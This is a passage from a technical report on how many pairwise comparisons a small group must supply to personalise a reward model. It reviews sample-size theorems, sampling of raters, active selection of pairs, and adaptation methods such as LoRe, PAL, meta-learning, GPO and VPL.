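With several weights, the same calculation applies along each independent direction in which groups can vary, and each direction has its own k. The figure of 800 comparisons for 32 weights may therefore be too high. Suppose groups differ substantially in only two directions, each with k = 20, and barely differ in the other 30, each with k = 2,000. After 20 comparisons, the group's own data get half the weight in each of the two important directions and 1% in each of the others, so the fit behaves as if it had about 1.3 free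 weights. The developer still has to learn from other groups which directions matter. Otherwise, a single penalty for all 32 weights will either fit too much noise or shrink the two important directions too much.

### Theorems about shared structure

Published theorems mostly agree with these calculations on the main point, that the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of free weights rather than the size of the whole model. They are much less useful for estimating the actual number.

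*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) compares fitting each group separately with fitting all groups through a common set of features. For a group fitted alone, it uses an earlier result that the error in the group's weights is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/N). Here N is the group's number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the length of the language model's internal description of a response, typically in the thousands. The multiplier in front grows exponentially with the largest score the reward model can give. Raising that maximum from 1 to 5 increases the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by a factor of about 875. With shared features, each group has only K mixing weights, where K is usually far smaller than d, and the error bound shrinks as the entire dataset grows. This result assumes that scores are linear in a known description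 of the response, that everyone's group is known, and that every group takes part in training. It therefore covers a minority inside the dataset but gives no guarantee for a group that turns up afterwards.

*Preference Completion* (2015) has a similar result for a table of users and items in which everyone's scores combine r underlying patterns. About r × (1 + items/users) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. With 5 patterns, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, that is 10 per user, but the sufficient condition also includes a factor of log²(users + items), about 58 here, which raises the number to nearly 600 before any unknown constant. Modelling each user separately would take about 35,000 by the same calculation, so sharing data across users still helps a lot. The result also assumes a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score responses that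 nobody has compared before.

For a new group with frozen features, the closest match is the main theorem of Chardon and colleagues, which assumes that the features are Gaussian and the logistic model is correct. If the number of comparisons n is at least c₁B(d + t), where d is the number of weights, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) a finite fit exists and its excess log loss is at most c₂(d + t)/n. Here B measures how strongly the features drive the choices, and is never below 2.7. The d/n rate therefore holds as soon as a fit reliably exists, not only when n is very large. However, the constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified. For two weights, 95% confidence and the smallest possible B, the condition is n ≥ 14c₁, which is 14 comparisons if c₁ is 1 and 1,400 if it is 100.

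Firmer preferences, meaning a larger B, make the overall size of the weights harder to estimate but their direction easier, and the direction alone decides which response scores higher. A group with strong tastes may thus need fewer comparisons to predict which response the majority prefers than to predict what share prefers it. Chardon and colleagues also prove a version for models that are wrong, as reward models surely are, but with a worse dependence on B. Even then, the excess is measured against the best weights on the available features, so it leaves out whatever those features miss.

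Those guarantees assume pairs drawn at random. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each new pair based on the user's earlier answers, so they use a bound that remains valid under such selection. If the features are bounded, the true weights lie within a region around the estimate whose radius is of order d log(n/δ). That region is too awkward to compute with, so they replace it with a simpler one that is larger by a factor of order e^d, which is about 400 for 6 weights and about 80 trillion for 32. They note that a better analysis might reduce this factor and that the method works well in practice. In one of their experiments, on PRISM conversations with preferences supplied largely by a language model playing the users, each user gave 40 answers and using more than six features helped little. For 6 weights and 40 answers, the d/(2n) rule gives an excess of 0.075 nats, so a penalty on the weights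 probably contributed to the result.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the developer wants to know. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank language models by their average usefulness to a population, without assuming that users have anything in common. For this goal, one comparison per user can give the wrong ranking, however many users there are. Suppose 60% of people score A 2 points above B and 40% score B 4 points above A. A wins 54% of single comparisons, although B is better by 0.4 points on average. To detect this, the developer must ask the same person about the same task repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average usefulness that matters. Predicting what a randomly drawn member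 will choose doesn't require repeats, because single comparisons from many users are enough to estimate the 54%.

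## Choosing which members and which pairs to ask

The estimates so far treat each comparison as independent evidence about the group, which is correct only if each answer comes from a different, randomly chosen member. A developer who repeatedly asks the same few volunteers will need more comparisons than the formulas suggest, and the extra number is easy to calculate. Choosing the pairs carefully should reduce the number needed, but evidence that this works with real people is limited.

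### How many members to ask

Suppose members differ in how often they choose the blunter response on some class of pairs. Part of the variance in the group's answers then comes from lasting differences between members, and the rest from each member's variation from one pair to the next. Call the between-member fraction c. It is also the correlation between two answers from the same member. If one member gives m answers, averaging them shrinks only the variation within that member, so the average has variance

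σ² × (c + (1 − c)/m),

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. One answer from each of m different members would give an average with variance σ²/m. Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)c.

Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons they are worth. For 100 comparisons and c = 0.2:

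| Members | Comparisons each | Design effect | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.2 | 83 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

If half the members of a group chose the blunter response 72% of the time and the other half chose it 28% of the time, c would be 0.2. Asking the same ten people more questions would then help less and less, because their answers can never be worth more than 10/c, or 50, independent answers. With k = 20, the earlier formula for combining a group's own answers with the population average would give the group's data 64% of the weight if ten members supplied the 100 comparisons and 81% if fifty did.

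The penalty depends heavily on c. If c is 0.02, 100 comparisons from ten members are worth 85 independent ones. If every member belongs firmly to one of two camps, c is 1 and the 100 comparisons are worth only ten. On everyday prompts c may be small, since Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a stranger's. On contested topics it could be much larger. A developer who doesn't know c loses little by asking more people, apart from the cost of finding them.

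### A theorem about raters

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from learning theory. They consider R randomly drawn raters who each give m comparisons. For any one fixed reward model, they bound the gap between its average loss on those comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

(1/(3R)) × [g + √(g² + 18gR(W/m + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

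Here W is the average variance of the loss within a rater and B is the variance of the average loss between raters, with the loss scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of comparisons per rater, m, divides only W, so if R stays fixed, the bound approaches a value above zero as m grows. The bound goes to zero as R grows, even when m is 1.

For example, with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence, ten raters with ten comparisons each give a bound of 0.28. Unlimited comparisons from the same ten raters lower it only to 0.27. Fifty raters with two comparisons each lower it to 0.10, and 100 raters with one each to 0.07. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest with one comparison per rater. These are worst-case guarantees, so the typical error would be smaller, but the ordering agrees with the table above.

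The theorem is about raters a developer samples to train a model for a whole population. Extending it to the members of one new group seems a fair analogy, because a group's comparisons also come from sampling members and giving each some pairs, but Barreto and colleagues do not prove anything about that case. Their experiments don't test the advice about fixed totals either. They varied the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100 and extended training in proportion, so that each rater still supplied about the same number of examples. Accuracy rose with the number of raters, but the total amount of data rose too.

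Both calculations assume random sampling, and volunteers are rarely a random sample. In another simulation, Barreto and colleagues trained reward models on raters whose tastes were distributed differently from those of the eventual users. The mismatch reduced accuracy for the adaptive model, and much more for the model that ignored who was choosing. If a community's most active members answer all the questions and have unusual tastes, collecting more of their answers will only make the estimate of their own tastes more precise.

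### What one answer each costs

If each member answers only once, the developer cannot measure how consistent members are or estimate c. As with the earlier 51/49 audience, the split alone doesn't show whether people have firm, opposite tastes or hardly care, so the developer cannot tell whether modelling two subgroups would help.

One compromise is to have 60 members answer once and 20 answer twice. With c = 0.2, those 100 comparisons are as informative as about 93 independent ones. The 20 members who answer twice give only a rough estimate of c, with a margin of about 0.4 either way, so a developer who needs a more precise estimate has to ask more members twice. To measure consistency, some members must also see the same pair again after a delay.

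Recruiting people isn't free either, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that collecting a few examples from each of many raters may not be feasible. If finding and briefing one member costs as much as q comparisons, then the most precise result for a given budget comes from

m = √(q(1 − c)/c)

comparisons per member. With c = 0.2 this is 2 when q is 1, and 6 when q is 9. The formula follows from multiplying the cost of each member by the variance that the member's answers leave, and finding the m that makes the product smallest. For a community that is hard to reach, five or six comparisons each may therefore be better value than one.

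### Choosing the next pair

Selecting pairs is most useful when informative pairs are rare. In the earlier example of direct and cautious communities, only one pair in five was informative, so a developer choosing at random needed about 85 pairs to obtain 17 informative ones. A developer who could recognise the informative pairs beforehand would need only those 17, and this fivefold reduction is the most that selection could achieve in that example. If half the pairs were informative, selection could save at most half the comparisons.

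Shenfeld and colleagues select pairs with a procedure from *active learning*, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The shared features are already fixed, and the procedure learns one user's weights as follows:

1. Ask the user about a random pair.
2. Fit the weights to all the answers so far, with a penalty that keeps them small.
3. Work out which new pair has the score gap that the answers so far leave most uncertain.
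4. Ask about that pair and go back to step 2.

In step 3, write x for the list of differences between the two responses' features. The uncertainty about the pair's score gap is proportional to

√(xᵀ H⁻¹ x), where H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the pairs already asked.

Here p is the predicted probability that the user prefers one response in an earlier pair, β is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much evidence the answers give about each combination of features.

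With only directness and caution as features, and β = 1, H starts with an entry of 1 for each. Suppose the user has answered four questions about pairs that differ by 2 points in directness and not at all in caution, and the model gives each response a 50% chance. Each answer adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the directness entry, which is now 5. Another pair of the same kind would score √(4/5), or 0.89, while a pair that differs by 2 points in caution alone would score √(4/1), or 2. The procedure therefore asks about caution next and, if the predictions stay at 50%, keeps doing so until it has asked four questions about caution too. An answer that the model could already predict adds less to the entry. At p = 90%, it would add 0.36 instead of 1.

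Shenfeld and colleagues generate new pairs, so they don't need existing ones. They calculate which combination of features they have the least evidence about, then generate two responses that lie in opposite directions along it. This could help a small community that has no pairs on its own topics.

*Information gain* is another common criterion for choosing pairs. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the uncertainty of the predicted answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's true scores were known. Maximising it favours questions whose answers the model cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

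The subtraction in the information gain distinguishes between pairs that have the same predicted split. Suppose a group is equally likely to be direct or cautious. On one pair, direct groups split 90/10 and cautious groups 10/90. On another, both split 50/50. The model predicts 50% for both pairs, so a rule that picks pairs with predictions near 50% would rank them equally. The information gain, however, is 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

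### How many answers selection saves

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their selection procedure with choosing pairs at random, using the same kind of model and users simulated by a language model. With 15 answers, their procedure performed as well as random choice did with more than 40. These users were well suited to selection. In one of the two datasets, each had exactly two traits, such as "concise" or "formal", from a list, and the responses were written to show contrasting traits.

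The same researchers tested the whole system with 28 volunteers, although the appendix breaks down results for only 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The procedure selected the first 15 pairs and learned the person's weights from those comparisons. To test the weights, the other 15 comparisons used random prompts and paired the default answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o with a version revised to suit the weights. The volunteers did not know that the session had two parts.

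The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some volunteers chose them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. This is encouraging, especially because the features came entirely from simulated users. But nobody in the study received randomly selected questions, so we can't tell whether selection reduced the number of questions needed. Volunteers also never saw answers revised to suit someone else's weights, so some of the 67% could come from revisions that nearly everyone would like.

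The older study by Bıyık and colleagues did test random choice, but with robots rather than language models. Ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf by comparing pairs of shots. Each person privately assigned different values to eight targets, and the robot had to learn those values as a function of shot speed and angle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions. A Gaussian process, a model that can represent curved relationships between features and scores, predicted 74% of test answers after 15 selected questions and 62% after 15 random ones. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about six of the 50 test answers.

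The third method in that study also selected its questions for information gain, but this did not make up for unsuitable features, and it reached only 62%. Its model was linear, so it could favour harder or softer shots but not medium ones, and it could not represent a preference for targets in the middle.

The largest recent test on people's own judgements uses screen designs instead of text. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of computer-generated app screens. Their method describes a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users, starting with equal weights. It selects questions by information gain, meaning it picks the pairs that best reveal which earlier users the new one resembles. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the earlier users who would have answered the same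 way.

Peng and colleagues treated each of the 20 as the new user in turn. Accuracy in predicting that person's choices was 61.12% with the equal mixture, before any questions, and 62.05% after eight selected questions. It rose by about 0.11 points per comparison, so a two-point gain would take around 18 comparisons if the trend continued. The 0.93-point gain is itself uncertain, because a comparable difference in the study had a margin of about 1.6 points either way. The offline results don't compare the selected questions with random ones, which may have done just as well.

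In the follow-up, 12 new users each answered eight selected questions, and the model then picked screens from sets of 16 candidates. Its picks won 60.35% of their comparisons, compared with 50.9% for a language model that chose from the same candidates using the user's written description of their tastes. The study did not include the equal mixture, which needs no questions and accounted for nearly all of the accuracy in the offline test, so the advantage may have come mostly from the earlier users' judgements.

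### Where selection goes wrong

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting pairs gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random, and made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The study used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Four language models with up to 7 billion parameters generated new responses during training, and other models judged the responses in place of people.

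The one clear benefit of selection was more stable training. Some training runs on random pairs badly damaged the general ability of Gemma-2B, one of the smallest models, and selection prevented this. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs did well because the freshly generated responses were already varied and informative. This fits the point that selection saves little when informative pairs are common.

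The result is weaker evidence about adapting a reward model to a small group. Oh and colleagues trained whole language models on datasets of 10,000 examples, whereas a group may supply 50 comparisons to fit a handful of weights. They also used a different selection rule, which took the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied scores. The model already predicts the outcome of those pairs with confidence, so a rule that selects pairs with uncertain score gaps might have done better.

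The rule for choosing pairs also has to suit the purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes two such rules. One picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval, regardless of how good the responses are. The other randomly draws a score for each response from its plausible range and compares the responses that score highest. The second rule concentrates on good responses, which suits a developer who wants to find the best answer. The first seems more suitable for predicting choices between responses of every quality.

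A common worry is that selected pairs produce noisy labels, because people may answer close calls inconsistently. In the screen-design study, Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their participants to reconsider the 106 pairs that had divided the panel most evenly, and the participants kept 92.7% of their choices. They could see their earlier answers while explaining them, which probably inflated this figure, but the result still suggests that a pair can divide people sharply without each person being unsure.

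For a group, however, firm disagreement between members is as much of a problem as indecision, because a pair that splits them 50/50 gives no information about what the majority prefers. The useful pairs are ones where groups differ from each other but the members of each group mostly agree. If a pair splits the whole population evenly, the split could be between groups or within them, and a developer needs comparisons from several other groups to tell which. Even on a useful pair, each answer will usually reveal less than one from a consistent individual. If two kinds of group split 70/30 and 30/70 on a pair, the information gain from one answer is 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the gain at 90/10 and 10/90.

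Selected pairs can also differ from the pairs the model will score in use. Bıyık and colleagues noticed this in their simulations, where most randomly generated robot movements were uninteresting. They tested on a deliberately varied set of movements, and warned that on a test set of mostly ordinary movements, random questions could look as good as selected questions or better. A community's chatbot will mostly face ordinary prompts, so selecting pairs may help less in use than in a test built from sharply contrasting pairs. Pairs written to differ as much as possible in one feature carry a similar risk, because people may react differently to an extreme version of a trait than to a mild one.

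### Selecting pairs for a group

None of these experiments selected pairs for a group. The procedure should need little change, because each new question can go to a different member while the answers update one set of group weights. The method of Peng and colleagues could similarly treat a new community as a mixture of earlier communities instead of earlier users. Asking one member at a time is slow, though, so most developers would send questions in batches. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models with batches of 50, which for many groups would be all the comparisons available. Developers would then have to choose every pair before seeing any of the new group's answers, though they could still use answers from other groups.

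Members could also help to choose the pairs, since they often know what their community argues about. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets people explore a robot's behaviours and compare whole sets of them at once. In the paper's expert evaluation, the interface produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison. But preferences from a single judgement about two sets are unlikely to be independent, so a developer should discount them as it would repeated answers from one member.

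A developer does not have to fix the number of comparisons in advance. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that keeps selecting pairs for a user until it meets a confidence condition. A stricter condition requires more questions. The condition depends on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, so the questions can end too early if the model's features omit something that matters to the group.

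*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* compares selected with random pairs on HH, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of people's judgements of text. But it trains a general reward model, so it does not measure how many answers selection saves when a model adapts to a new group. On that question, the 2.7-fold saving comes from simulated users, and the clearest result with people rests on 50 answers about mini-golf. A developer should therefore budget for random pairs, asking each member about one or two where recruitment is cheap. Selecting half the pairs and drawing the rest at random from the community's real prompts would limit the damage if the selection rule turned out to be poor.

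## Choosing and fitting a model that adapts from few comparisons

The developer has to use a group's comparisons to predict its preferences between new pairs. Some methods fit a few weights to the comparisons, while others pass them through a network trained on other people's data to interpret them. With only 10 to 50 comparisons, every method has to rely heavily on assumptions drawn from other people's data, and the methods differ mostly in which assumptions they use.

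### A separate model for each group

The most direct approach is to train a reward model on the group's comparisons alone. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this as one of the baselines for their own method. For each group, they added a small scoring layer to a language model and trained it only on that group's examples.

Even a small layer has too many weights to fit from a small group's comparisons. *LoRe* uses an existing reward model to describe each response with 4,096 numbers, so a linear layer on top has 4,096 weights. At Candès and Sur's threshold of two comparisons per weight, a fit with finite weights would take more than 8,000 comparisons. With 50, some set of weights will reproduce every answer even if the members had answered at random, so a perfect fit to the group's own comparisons is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the group.

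Developers sometimes train a small add-on to a large model instead of the whole model, but even the add-on has too many parameters to fit well from a few comparisons. The smallest standard add-on to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters. A penalty on large weights keeps the fitted weights finite, but it provides no information about which of the 4,096 directions people disagree on.

Shenfeld and colleagues say that training a separate model for each user typically takes thousands of examples, and the developer also has to train and store every model. A separate model makes sense only for a group that can supply that many examples and whose preferences depend on things that can't be learned from other people's comparisons.

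### Weights on shared features

The usual alternative is the weighted sum described earlier,

r(response) = w₁ × feature 1 + … + w_d × feature d,

with d weights for each group. Barreto and colleagues fit it as follows:

1. Collect comparisons from many people, with an anonymous identifier for the person who made each one.
2. Replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, one per feature.
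3. Adjust the features and every person's weights together, to make everyone's choices as probable as possible.
4. Freeze the features.
5. For a new group, fit only the d weights to its comparisons by logistic regression.

The identifiers are essential. If half the people like directness and half dislike it equally, their choices cancel out in the pooled data, and a model trained without identifiers predicts best by ignoring directness. Training therefore does not push the network to measure it. Barreto and colleagues also refitted only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without identifiers, to each simulated user. This did about as well as not adapting the model.

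Fitting the new group's weights is easy because, with fixed features, the loss has only one minimum, which the search will reach from any starting point. Training the features is harder because the model multiplies unknown features by unknown weights, and the search can settle on a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a table of answers, with one row per user and one column per pair. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and use the result as rough starting values for both weights and features. They then improve both by maximum likelihood. The table is informative only if several people have judged the same pairs, which is not the case in PRISM.

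The solution also isn't unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves every score unchanged, and so do many less obvious changes. A developer therefore can't compare weights from two training runs, and a weight of 0.8 may not correspond to anything a person could name.

A model with too few features can't express how people differ, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many may effectively become a collection of separate models. For example, if there are as many features as training users, each feature could be one user's scoring function, and a new group would then have to be described as a mixture of individual users' quirks.

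For a new user, Shenfeld and colleagues use the penalty on squared weights described earlier and minimise

sum of log(1 + e^(−w·x)) + (β/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where x is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, w·x is the score gap, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With no comparisons, this predicts 50% for every pair, which is worse than the population baseline, so a developer should centre the penalty on the population's weights instead.

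### When the weights cannot be negative

*LoRe* calls its shared features base reward functions and requires each user's weights on them to be non-negative and add up to 1. During training, it averages the loss over each user's comparisons and then adds up these averages, so a user with many comparisons doesn't count for more than a user with few. For a new user, it keeps the base functions fixed and finds the permitted weights that make that user's choices most probable.

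The restriction on signs prevents *LoRe* from representing some groups' preferences. Suppose directness is the only feature. In the method of Barreto and colleagues, a group that likes direct answers can have a weight of 1 and a group that dislikes them a weight of −1. In *LoRe*, a single weight must equal 1, so both groups get the same scores however many comparisons they label. Dropping the requirement that weights add up to 1 wouldn't help, because a positive weight of any size still ranks the more direct response higher.

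With a second base function that measures the opposite of directness, *LoRe* can represent both groups. Weights of 1 and 0 describe the group that likes directness, 0 and 1 the group that dislikes it, and 0.5 and 0.5 a group that doesn't care. The two weights add up to 1, so there is still only one number to estimate and the restriction doesn't require extra comparisons. However, the training data must include people with the opposite taste. If everyone in training valued caution at least a little, nothing in the data would lead training to produce a base function that penalises it. *LoRe* could then give a new community that dislikes cautious answers a weight of zero on caution, but not a negative one.

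Fixing the weights' total also limits how strong a preference the model can predict. A group's score gap on a pair can't exceed the largest gap from any single base function, so predictions for a group with very strong preferences may stay too close to 50%. The fixed total helps when comparisons are few, though, because it stops the weights from growing without limit.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar restriction but models preference differently. In its *ideal-point model*, each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and is more likely to prefer the response closer to it. The method learns K prototype points from everyone's comparisons, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of these prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

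If two prototypes are at 0 and 4 on a scale of directness, a group that weights them equally has its ideal point at 2. The squared distance from that point is 1 for a response at 3 and 4 for a response at 0. Putting the difference of 3 into the sigmoid gives a 95% probability that the group prefers the more direct response. For a group with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the ideal point is at 1 and that probability falls to 5%. The group with its ideal point at 2 would also prefer a moderately direct response to either a very blunt or a very evasive one. A weighted sum cannot represent that preference if directness is its only feature, though training might produce another feature for moderate directness.

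Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, so a group could want bluntness in a code review and tact in a letter of condolence. *LoRe* points out that this version is a special case of its weighted sum, so the limits on non-negative weights apply there too. In both versions, the developer fits only the K weights to a new user's comparisons and keeps the prototypes fixed. Before the new user has supplied any comparisons, the developer can use the average of the known users' ideal points.

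### One gradient step by hand

Another way to stay close to what other people prefer is to start from shared weights and move only a short distance. Suppose a population's weights are 0.5 on directness and 0.5 on caution, and three members of a new group make one comparison each. Write p for the probability that the starting weights give to the member's actual choice. One step of gradient descent gives

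new w = old w + α × sum of (1 − p)x,

where x is again the feature difference, chosen minus rejected, and α is the step size. A choice that the model already expected has p near 1 and hardly moves the weights.

| Difference in directness | Difference in caution | Probability of the choice before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | 38% | 54% |
| +2 | 0 | 73% | 80% |
| −1 | +1 | 50% | 40% |

The top row is the pair from the start of the report, and the member chose response A. The pair's score gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so p is 38%. For directness, the sum is 0.62 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 − 0.50 × 1 = 0.66, and for caution it is −0.62 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 = −0.74. With α = 0.3, the weight on directness becomes 0.70 and the weight on caution becomes 0.28.

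The step changes predictions about pairs the group has never seen. If one response is 2 points more direct and 3 points less cautious than another, its predicted chance of winning rises from 38% with the starting weights to 64% with the new ones. The choice in the bottom row of the table has become less probable because the member who made it disagreed with the other two.

The other fitting rules produce different weights from the same answers. Each pair in the table below lists the weight on directness, then the weight on caution. Both penalties have strength β = 1.

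| Fitting rule | Without the dissenting member | With all three members |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | No finite answer | 0.80, 0.06 |
| Penalty on distance from zero | 0.63, −0.39 | 0.38, −0.10 |
| Penalty on distance from 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00, −0.02 | 0.71, 0.24 |
| Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.87, 0.13 |
| One step from 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.13 | 0.70, 0.28 |

With two comparisons, unpenalised logistic regression fails for the reason given earlier. With all three, one gradient step gives weights close to those from the fit that penalises distance from the same starting point. Stopping early and using a prior both limit how far a few answers can move the model. In every row with finite weights, the dissenting member's single choice changes them noticeably, so weights fitted to three comparisons are weak evidence of the group's preferences.

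### Learning where to start

In the worked example, the starting weights were simply given. Cai and colleagues train them, in a method they call *Meta Reward Modeling*. It belongs to *meta-learning*, in which a model practises adapting to many small tasks so that it adapts well to a new one. Here each training user is a task. The model has two base reward functions, and each user has one weight on each of them. Training repeats two loops:

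- The *inner loop* starts from the shared weights and takes one gradient step on 10% of a user's comparisons, exactly as in the example above.
- The *outer loop* measures the adapted weights' loss on the user's other comparisons, then adjusts the shared starting weights and the base functions to reduce it.

The outer loop accounts for how the starting weights affect the result of the inner step. It therefore searches for weights from which one step on a few comparisons leads to good predictions, rather than weights that suit most users without that step. For a new user, the developer runs only the inner loop.

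Some users still have a high loss after adaptation, and Cai and colleagues give them more influence in the outer loop. They multiply each user's loss by

sigmoid((loss − τ)/γ),

where τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. With their setting of γ = 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold has a multiplier of 73%, and a user 0.5 below it has 27%. They prefer this to dropping the easier users altogether, which can make training unstable.

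The extra weight is useful when a user's loss is high because their tastes are unusual, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a high loss can also mean the user answers inconsistently. The problem would be worse for groups. A community that splits 55/45 on most pairs has a high loss even under a perfect model, so this rule would keep giving it extra influence even when predictions could not improve. A developer could subtract an estimate of each group's lowest possible loss, but that takes several answers to the same pairs.

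A developer who expects 20 comparisons from each new group should probably use about 20 in the inner loop during training. The two numbers differed in the experiments on Reddit summaries, where the inner loop used about 10 or 15 of each training user's 100 or 150 comparisons, while new users supplied 50.

The inner step may also be very small. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with an inner learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Standard Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If they apply it in the standard way, one step moves each of the two weights by about 0.001. To shift a prediction from 50% to 55%, the two base functions' score gaps on that pair would then have to add up to about 200. A developer who adopts this method should check how far the weights move, because if they barely move, the predictions may come almost entirely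 from the shared part.

### Networks that take the comparisons as input

The methods so far fit something to the new group. A trained network can instead take the group's comparisons and a new pair as input and predict which option in the pair the group prefers. Its weights don't change when a new group arrives.

Zhao and colleagues do this in Group Preference Optimization (GPO), with a small transformer, the type of network used inside language models. The transformer is separate from the language model, which only converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Each round of training has four steps:

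1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Pick a number m at random, from 1 up to one less than the group's number of examples.
3. Put m randomly chosen examples in the *context*, with their answers, and make the rest *targets*, with their answers hidden.
4. Predict the targets' answers from the context, and adjust the transformer to make the true answers more probable.

A group with 30 examples can therefore provide many different training tasks, such as predicting 22 answers from 8 examples, or 9 answers from 21. Because m varies, the transformer has to learn how much weight to give the examples, whether it has one or twenty. In the earlier formula for combining a group's average with the population's, k controls this weight. GPO is never trained with an empty context, so a developer should use the population baseline until the first comparison arrives.

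Zhao and colleagues make two changes to a standard transformer. First, they remove position information, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result, and they join each example and its answer into a single input to keep them matched. Second, they prevent the targets from influencing each other, so the prediction for one pair doesn't depend on which other pairs the developer is scoring.

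The original GPO used survey shares. Cai and colleagues applied it to comparisons by giving the transformer pairs that a user had already compared. These pairs would be noisier evidence about a group than survey shares.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a separate *encoder* to turn a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, which represents how that user's preferences differ from other people's. The reward model then calculates a score r(response, z) from the response and z. In the implementation that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, a language model converts each response into numbers, and a two-layer network calculates the score from these numbers and z.

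Variational Preference Learning (VPL) trains both parts together to maximise

average log probability of the choices given z − KL(encoder's distribution, prior),

where the prior is a fixed distribution for z and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If z is a single number and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an encoder output with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 0.82 nats. Moving z there pays off only if the choices' log probability rises by more than that.

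This penalty discourages the encoder from fitting noise, much as the penalty on weights limits overfitting in logistic regression. But if each user's comparisons carry little information, the penalty may lead training to leave z at the prior for everyone, which makes the model a population baseline and the encoder useless. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) modifies a related method so that z influences the score more when a user's preferences are clear and less when they are uncertain.

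An encoder is fast, but it can use comparisons only in ways that were useful during training. If a new group's tastes are unlike those of any training user, the encoder may produce a poor z, and more comparisons won't necessarily correct it. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its weights keep moving towards the values that best fit the group's answers, within the limits of the features. In *LoRe*'s experiments, the vectors that VPL produced barely changed as a new user supplied more comparisons. The same was true of PAL, even though PAL fits its weights.

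Developers usually train these networks on single users, because datasets contain many more users than groups. A divided community's comparisons will look like those of one inconsistent person, so a network trained on individuals may treat disagreement between members as inconsistency.

### Language models with examples or a persona

A developer can use a general language model without training it further, by putting a group's comparisons in the prompt and asking which of two new responses the group would prefer. When Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten examples from each simulated user, two models from 2024 did no better than chance. But those simulated users cared about properties such as the number of adverbs, and current models are much stronger, so the result doesn't rule out the approach for real communities.

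Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a language model to make better use of the examples. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, works much like GPO but with text. Each round picks a training user, puts some of that user's comparisons in the prompt, and adjusts the language model to favour the response the user chose in a comparison outside the prompt. There is no separate reward model. The score of a response is

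β × log(its probability with training / its probability without training),

where the trained model has the user's comparisons in its prompt. The training loss pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β), which prevents the gap from growing without limit.

Singh and colleagues describe N comparisons as an N-bit description of a user, which can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Ten comparisons could in principle distinguish 1,024. The practical limit is much lower for a group. In the earlier example of two kinds of group that split 70/30 and 30/70, each answer carried about 0.12 bits, so eight answers together carried less than one bit.

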